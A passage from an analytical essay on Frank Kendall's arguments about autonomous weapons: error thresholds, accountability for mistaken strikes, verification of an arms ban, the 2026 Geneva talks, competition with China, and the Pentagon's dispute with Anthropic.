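Early human decisions also protect nobody if they are bad. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine after homing in on the propane tanks of a petrol station. The New York Times reported that the drone was fully autonomous, but Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, was less sure. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that a person had chosen to attack gas cylinders and had picked the petrol station. If early decisions count as control, people had a good deal of control over that drone.

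### Two kinds of error

At the Reagan forum, Kendall dismissed the idea of a "rogue robot" that shoots everything in sight. He was more concerned that the AI might make one of two ordinary mistakes, either failing to engage a target it should have engaged or striking civilians or American and allied forces, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says*. In 2024 he told Breaking Defense that human control leaves "a lot of gray space" between these mistakes. The gray space concerns how certain one must be that something is a threat before firing, and how confident one must be that the shot will not kill civilians unnecessarily.

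With any given software, reducing one kind of mistake usually means accepting more of the other. Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that an aircraft is hostile and fires if *p* is above a set threshold. With a higher threshold it spares more airliners and lets more bombers through. If shooting down the wrong aircraft is *r* times as bad as letting an enemy escape, the expected harm from firing is (1 − *p*) × *r* and the expected harm from holding fire is *p*. Firing is then the better choice only when

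*p* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

If a wrongful kill is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the drone should be at least 90% certain before it fires, and if it is 99 times as bad, at least 99% certain. But if the target aircraft may be carrying a nuclear weapon towards a city, letting it through could be the worse mistake, in which case the threshold falls below 50%.

Flight tests cannot supply the value of *r*, which is a moral and legal judgment. A person can set it well before the fight, so this form of human control does not slow the machine down. The law restricts the choice. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants the "basic rule" of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but that duty does not oblige armed forces to fire at every enemy they see. Kendall suggests in his book that armies should perhaps accept less harm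 to civilians from autonomous weapons than they do now, and certainly no more. Accepting less harm would mean a higher *r* in the formula.

All of this assumes that when the software reports 90% certainty, it is right nine times out of ten. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that targeting software can be wrong while reporting high certainty in conditions that differ from its training, and that operators won't reliably notice. A strict threshold does little to protect against such errors.

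### Who would answer for a mistaken strike

"You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," Kendall said at the Reagan forum. He wanted to find a way to hold people accountable for what AI did, rather than limit what it could do. He had not yet decided which people, and in July 2024 he was still asking whether it should be the user, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command. He thought the rules were clear and that the Air Force knew how to impose them on its systems.

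By 2026 Kendall had concluded that responsibility for an autonomous weapon should extend to its designers, its testers, the officials who buy and field it, the military operators and the political decision-makers. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from *Lethal Autonomy*, he proposes that they all have a legal duty to ensure that the weapon will not violate the law of armed conflict. Courts would consider intent or the degree of negligence, as they do in criminal and personal injury cases. In some cases liability could be strict, meaning that a party is liable for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Kendall also suggests that a designated official and organisation should test the weapon and verify that it complies, much as authorities certify that aircraft are safe to fly.

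In a hypothetical case, the Air Force sends a drone to shoot down enemy transport aircraft over a strait, and the drone destroys a civilian cargo plane with a crew of four. The designers had little radar data on that type of plane and told the testers so. The testers were behind schedule and tried the software only against military aircraft. The certifying official approved the software without asking about civilian aircraft. The commander relied on the certificate and extended the patrol into a known civilian air route. The operator had four seconds' warning and did nothing.

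The operator is closest to the trigger but probably deserves the least blame. Under Kendall's scheme, the testers and the certifying official look negligent. So does the commander, because a certificate does not excuse sending the drone into a civilian air route. The designers did at least part of their duty by giving a warning, though a court might ask why they delivered the software at all. If strict liability applied, the government or the manufacturer would owe the families compensation regardless of who was at fault.

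The investigators would need good records to work this out. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for documenting the decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers make throughout a system's life, in a form that allows independent review. For drones whose software changes often, the records would also need to include which version was flying and what its designers had told the testers about it.

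### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that in most cases nobody could be held responsible for a machine's unlawful strike. A crime generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. The machine has no state of mind, the commander did not order that particular strike, and the programmer neither intended nor foresaw it. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a machine without a state of mind cannot commit a crime, and the commander may not understand it well enough to predict what it will do.

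Civil courts offer little help either. The US government is presumed immune from such suits, and so are contractors who build a weapon to the government's specifications without deliberately misleading it. In the hypothetical case, nobody meant to kill the crew, so under existing law the families might see no conviction and receive no damages.

Kendall replies that courts already deal with degrees of negligence, and that the people who "unleash indiscriminate autonomous killers on innocent victims" can be held accountable like anyone else. The duties he proposes strengthen this reply considerably, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that the testers had a duty to test the software against civilian aircraft and neglected it, not that they foresaw the loss of this plane. Legislators would have to decide when such neglect is a crime, and Kendall leaves that standard to legal theorists.

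This would close much of the gap, but not all of it. If everyone does their job properly and the software still fails in a way nobody could have predicted, there is no negligence to punish. Strict liability could compensate the families if Congress lifted the immunities. Human Rights Watch answers that compensation is not the same as blame. Human soldiers also kill civilians in honest mistakes that nobody is punished for, so this kind of gap already exists. It would become more serious if software that learns often fails in unpredictable ways.

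The certifying official would also need a standard to certify against, which would be hardest to set for weighing civilian deaths. The law is unsettled even when a person approves the strike. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify the standard for a commander who acts on an AI's recommendation. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a US Senate committee approved a defence bill in June 2026. The bill takes a position close to Kendall's, emphasising ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

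Finally, someone has to enforce the duties. Kendall admits in the book that the law of armed conflict may be enforced inconsistently. In November 2026, he returned to the problem in *What Should Accountability Look Like for the Department of Defense?* (Kendall, 2026), an article about the Trump administration's Pentagon. He argues that failing to hold its leaders accountable for abuses would invite future officials to repeat them. If officials can escape the consequences of their own orders, they will find it even easier to blame a strike on software.

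## His case against a ban and the race with China

Kendall thinks a ban on autonomous weapons would fail, and he offers his scheme of accountability instead. He writes in *Lethal Autonomy* that he is "all for effective arms control", provided it is "meaningful and enforceable". He argues that the banned weapons would be hard to define, that cheating would be easy, and that the technology will arrive whatever governments agree. Much of his argument depends on whether enforceability is the right test, since many existing arms treaties would fail it.

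### Where a ban would draw the line

Kendall rejects distinguishing between defensive and offensive weapons, because an air defence battery can shoot down an airliner. He also sees no natural cutoff for autonomy, since software that finds targets, infers an enemy's intentions and plans an attack improves gradually. Banning weapons on all uncrewed vehicles would be clearer, but he says it would also tend to ban cruise missiles, which no major power would accept, and would still let the software in a crewed aircraft decide when to fire.

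The history of the talks supports him. Diplomats first met on the subject in Geneva in 2014, and UN Geneva (2025) reported that 11 years later they still had no consensus on a definition.

Yet the Pentagon has a workable definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC's definition leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target chosen in advance, so it probably excludes most cruise missiles.

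In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes a ban only on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly. Armed forces could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on what those weapons target and on where, for how long and on what scale they operate.

Under these rules, a supervised drone that hunts bombers for ten minutes in airspace without civilian traffic would probably be legal. The Russian drone that homed in on propane tanks at a petrol station would be illegal because the ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, though the ban on targeting people might not apply to an attack on objects. This largely answers Kendall's point about the airliner, because the rules would depend on how an army uses the battery, not on whether it counts as defensive.

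A ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons would be harder to define, because nobody has said how much unpredictability is acceptable, and even the X-62A's agents sometimes behaved in ways their testers did not expect. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, but the ICRC (2026) complained in August that the draft text for the Geneva talks did not include one. Kendall is therefore too pessimistic about whether anyone can define a clear limit, though he is right that governments have not agreed on one.

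A treaty of this kind would also miss software that only advises people. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an American missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. According to a Military Times investigation cited there, the likely cause was old data in the Pentagon's Maven system, which still listed the school as a military compound. The ICRC's definition excludes such tools, but a duty like the one Kendall proposes for autonomous weapons could cover the people who maintain and use them.

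### The hidden switch

In a modern weapon, the human decision to fire usually arrives as a digital signal. Kendall compares this signal to a trigger and says he has heard nobody object to automating everything else. To cheat on a ban, a government would only have to let the software send the signal itself. He thinks inspectors could catch this only with extremely detailed design information and very intrusive access, which nations would refuse.

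Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concedes most of this. Altmann, a physicist who favours a ban, accepts that armed forces would not let inspectors read their software, and that they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. He therefore proposes to check attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, and who was in command. The weapon separately records when it fired.
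2. Computers at both ends turn these records into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from its code.
3. The station immediately sends its code to the weapon, as proof that a link between them existed.
4. An international body collects the codes. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, it requests some of the full records and checks that they still produce the same codes.

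The codes would show that nobody had changed a record, but not that it was honest to begin with. An army could film an officer sitting at the controls while the software made every decision. Suppose inspectors examine a share *s* of attacks at random and recognise a fake with probability *d*. If a country carries out *n* illegal attacks, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ.

If the country carries out 100 illegal attacks and the inspectors examine 5% of all attacks, they will almost certainly catch it, provided they recognise every fake. If they recognise only one fake in twenty, the chance of catching it drops to about 22%. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study how countries could cheat.

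Wreckage could provide other evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that a downed drone with no means of receiving commands was probably autonomous, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. Reactions too fast for a person would be another clue. But a drone with both a radio and a capable chip could have been autonomous or remotely controlled, and this is the kind of weapon Kendall has in mind. Sophisticated drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

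These methods would probably catch careless or widespread cheating, but not an option a country kept in reserve for a major war. Altmann's scheme also requires a working radio link for each attack. That would rule out autonomous attacks when the enemy is jamming communications, when armed forces have the best reason to want them.

### Treaties without inspectors

The record of arms control supports Kendall's view that governments will refuse intrusive inspections. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026.

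But nearly 40% of the 128 agreements had no oversight, so governments evidently see some value in treaties they cannot police. The ICRC's favourite precedent is the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such weapons were widely used. The precedent is imperfect because blinding lasers offered armies little they could not get by other means, while Kendall expects the advantages of lethal autonomy to become increasingly obvious.

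The treaty on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, is a closer comparison. It has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons openly. Tefera and colleagues argue that the treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users, but they do not measure this harm, and it did not stop either army. They also admit that agreements without enforcement are fragile.

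A better reply to Kendall is that secret autonomy is less useful than it sounds. ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars who campaign for robot arms control, argued that states could start with a simple pledge and add detailed limits later, since large programmes would be difficult to conceal. Kendall's own views support this, because he says operators need a lot of practice with autonomous weapons before they can rely on them. The more people take part in that practice, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it, so the training is harder to hide than the switch that makes a weapon autonomous. A state determined to cheat could still train with a human approving every shot, then remove the human when war came.

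A country that obeyed a ban could also switch to full autonomy easily. If it had automated everything except the final decision, it could respond to cheating with a software update, whereas a country that discovers a rival's secret nuclear arsenal may need years to build its own. The cheating country would have the advantage of surprise, mainly in the first battles. That might be enough to win a short war, but it is a smaller danger than Kendall's argument implies.

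Kendall himself has described restraint in using an autonomous weapon that no inspector enforced. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), he recalled commanding a Hawk air defence battery in Europe in 1975. His console had a switch marked "automatic", which would have let the battery shoot down aircraft on its own. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he said. He was describing peacetime, so his account is only modest evidence of what crews would do under attack.

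### Machines in place of soldiers

Kendall also doubts a ban would be a good idea even if it worked. He asks why anyone would prefer people to "kill and be killed in war" when machines could do both. He gives the example of infantry patrols, which often serve to draw fire and so reveal where the enemy is. He would much rather send a cheap robot to do this.

This is a good argument for using robots, but not for lethal autonomy. A robot sent down a trail to draw fire does not need to decide whom to kill, or even to carry a gun. Autonomous targeting strengthens Kendall's case only when the robot has to shoot back and no person can approve the shot in time.

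The argument also works best if both sides send machines. Before long one side will run out of them, and Kendall does not explain why it would surrender then instead of sending people. If it did send people, the other side's machines could target them, which concerns the UN and the Red Cross. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported their joint warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. A treaty that banned only such targeting would have little effect on Kendall's contest between machines.

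The ICRC adds that people who promote new weapons often promise more humane wars, yet today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a reason to distrust the promise, but it does not show that autonomy would make matters worse, since people chose most of the targets in those wars.

### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

Finally, Kendall claims that nobody can stop lethal autonomy or even slow it "appreciably". Much of the underlying technology has civilian uses, and some governments and armed groups will adopt the weapons whatever the ethical objections. The ICRC agrees that autonomous weapons are already in use. But a treaty could limit how armed forces use the technology without stopping the technology itself. Chemical weapons are illegal and the chemical industry still thrives, though the treaty that bans those weapons has inspectors.

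Governments had a chance to prove Kendall wrong in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and any of its 128 parties can block a decision because they decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Løvold's account, the draft at about 2 a.m. called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".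 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither.

States have agreed to develop rules without deciding whether these will be legally binding or prohibit anything. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, notes that states must agree on the instrument itself by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, called it a "watered-down mandate".

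This fits Kendall's prediction that major powers would resist limits, but not his explanation. Løvold describes the last night's dispute as one over whether to negotiate prohibitions at all, with no mention of hidden switches or inspections. Better verification would probably not have changed Russia's vote.

Supporters of a treaty could still leave the consensus process, as the states behind the cluster munitions treaty did in 2007. Tefera and colleagues recommend this, with a deadline and majority voting. Leaving would probably produce a stronger text, but without the countries whose weapons worry Kendall most.

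### Kendall on China

China is the main reason Kendall thinks the United States cannot wait. As Air Force secretary he liked to list his top three priorities as "China, China, and China". He told ChinaTalk in March 2026 that he had worried about the country since 2010, when he returned to government after 15 years away and saw how China was modernising its forces. He considers it a more formidable opponent than the Soviet Union was.

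He believes the United States and China are racing to automate their forces. "I couldn't say we were winning right now," he said in the same interview, adding that the two were close. He worries less about American technology than about American habits, and fears that Chinese leaders will be more willing to abandon old ways of fighting.

His answer is "range, quantity at cost, and autonomy", a formula he and other Pentagon officials worked out under President Obama. Each part addresses a problem US forces would face in a war in the Pacific. China can strike nearby American bases with long-range missiles, so US forces need to fight from further away. They also need weapons cheap enough to buy and lose in large numbers. Autonomy would let them use that many weapons, because one pilot could not steer several drones by hand while flying a fighter.

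The Collaborative Combat Aircraft only partly follows this formula. It is meant to provide numbers and autonomy, but it will work with fighters that Kendall describes as relatively short-ranged. He criticises the armed services for merely adding drones to the equipment they already have. He admits that he did this "in a way" too, although he planned for each fighter to control several drones.

Kendall also cited China in arguing against restraint. In the New York Times report *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits* (Lipton, 2023), he said that insisting on individual human decisions could mean losing. He did not expect America's opponents to accept such a limit, and thought they would gain a huge advantage if the United States adopted it alone. In July 2024 he told Breaking Defense that adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all". He expected them to build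 weapons for effectiveness without regard to civilian harm, and to loosen their rules further as the fighting got harder.

There is little evidence for or against this prediction in China's case. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent record of how it treats civilians in battle. It is certainly developing the weapons. Lipton listed China with the United States among the countries making rapid progress, and in 2022 China displayed a drone designed to accompany crewed fighters.

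China's official position is ambiguous. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it classed weapons as unacceptable only if they were impossible to switch off and could keep learning by themselves, among other conditions. Hardly any real weapon would qualify. That gives Kendall grounds for suspicion. But Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the November text and does not mention China.

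Kendall's point about a "huge advantage" is also an argument against limits on the United States alone. The proposal in Geneva would have applied to every country that joined, so it would have disadvantaged the United States only if rivals cheated or stayed out. That is possible, but Washington cannot find out by opposing a shared limit whether China would accept one.

Critics add that warnings about the race help to cause it. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* notes that the United States, Russia and others each justify their programmes as necessary to stop adversaries gaining an advantage. Altmann expects a "race to the bottom", in which fear of a faster rival leads armed forces to deploy weapons that are likely to break the law. Kendall's book contains some evidence for this, as he reports hearing representatives of several democracies say that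 they will pursue the technology because less principled countries will. He takes this as a sign that nobody can stop it, but it equally shows that these democracies' decisions depend on what they expect others to do, and a treaty is meant to change those expectations.

Kendall's fear is still rational. If China is going to automate its forces regardless, American restraint will not prevent a race and might cause the United States to lose it. The critics' argument is stronger against the speed of the race. A government can buy autonomous weapons and still refuse to let fear of a rival's lead shorten their testing.

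### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

That pressure was visible in January 2026, when a Pentagon memo called for faster adoption of AI to achieve "Military AI Dominance", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The group says the memo "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The directive containing that requirement was still awaiting revision in July, so the memo's legal effect is unclear.

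On 27 February the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on using its products for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company labelled a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

Kendall discussed the dispute with ChinaTalk a week later and criticised both sides. He sympathised with the government's refusal to accept the terms, because officials could not keep track of different restrictions in every contract. He said a company that expects a customer to misuse its product should not sell it to them. But he called the treatment of Anthropic "outrageous" and "an abuse of power". He thought the label punished the company for failing to agree and had nothing to do with any risk it posed.

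Kendall would prefer Congress to start work on regulating AI, perhaps through a new agency with the necessary expertise. He wants rules that do not slow the country down dramatically, but he opposes the Trump administration's policy of not regulating AI and attacking states that try to write their own rules.

His objection to contract terms depends partly on his statement that laws and policies already prohibit the uses Anthropic feared. This conflicts with Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after a senior review and exempts some from that review. US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons, according to a briefing packet from CDA, a Connecticut debating association. The law of armed conflict bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, but it has no general rule against machines that choose their targets.

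He is closer to the truth on surveillance. The Constitution and federal statutes restrict spying on Americans, although they don't fully settle what counts as mass surveillance.

The mistake about weapons matters because OpenAI accepted the wording "any lawful use." If fully autonomous killing were already illegal, that wording would exclude it and Anthropic's clause would have been redundant. Since it can be legal, the clause would have added a restriction.

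Regulation could impose the same restriction on every supplier, as Kendall would like. It would also avoid most of his objections to a treaty, because the US government can inspect its own software and does not need a foreign power's consent. Congress would still have to define which weapons the rule covered, and Kendall says in his book that he does not know how to do that.
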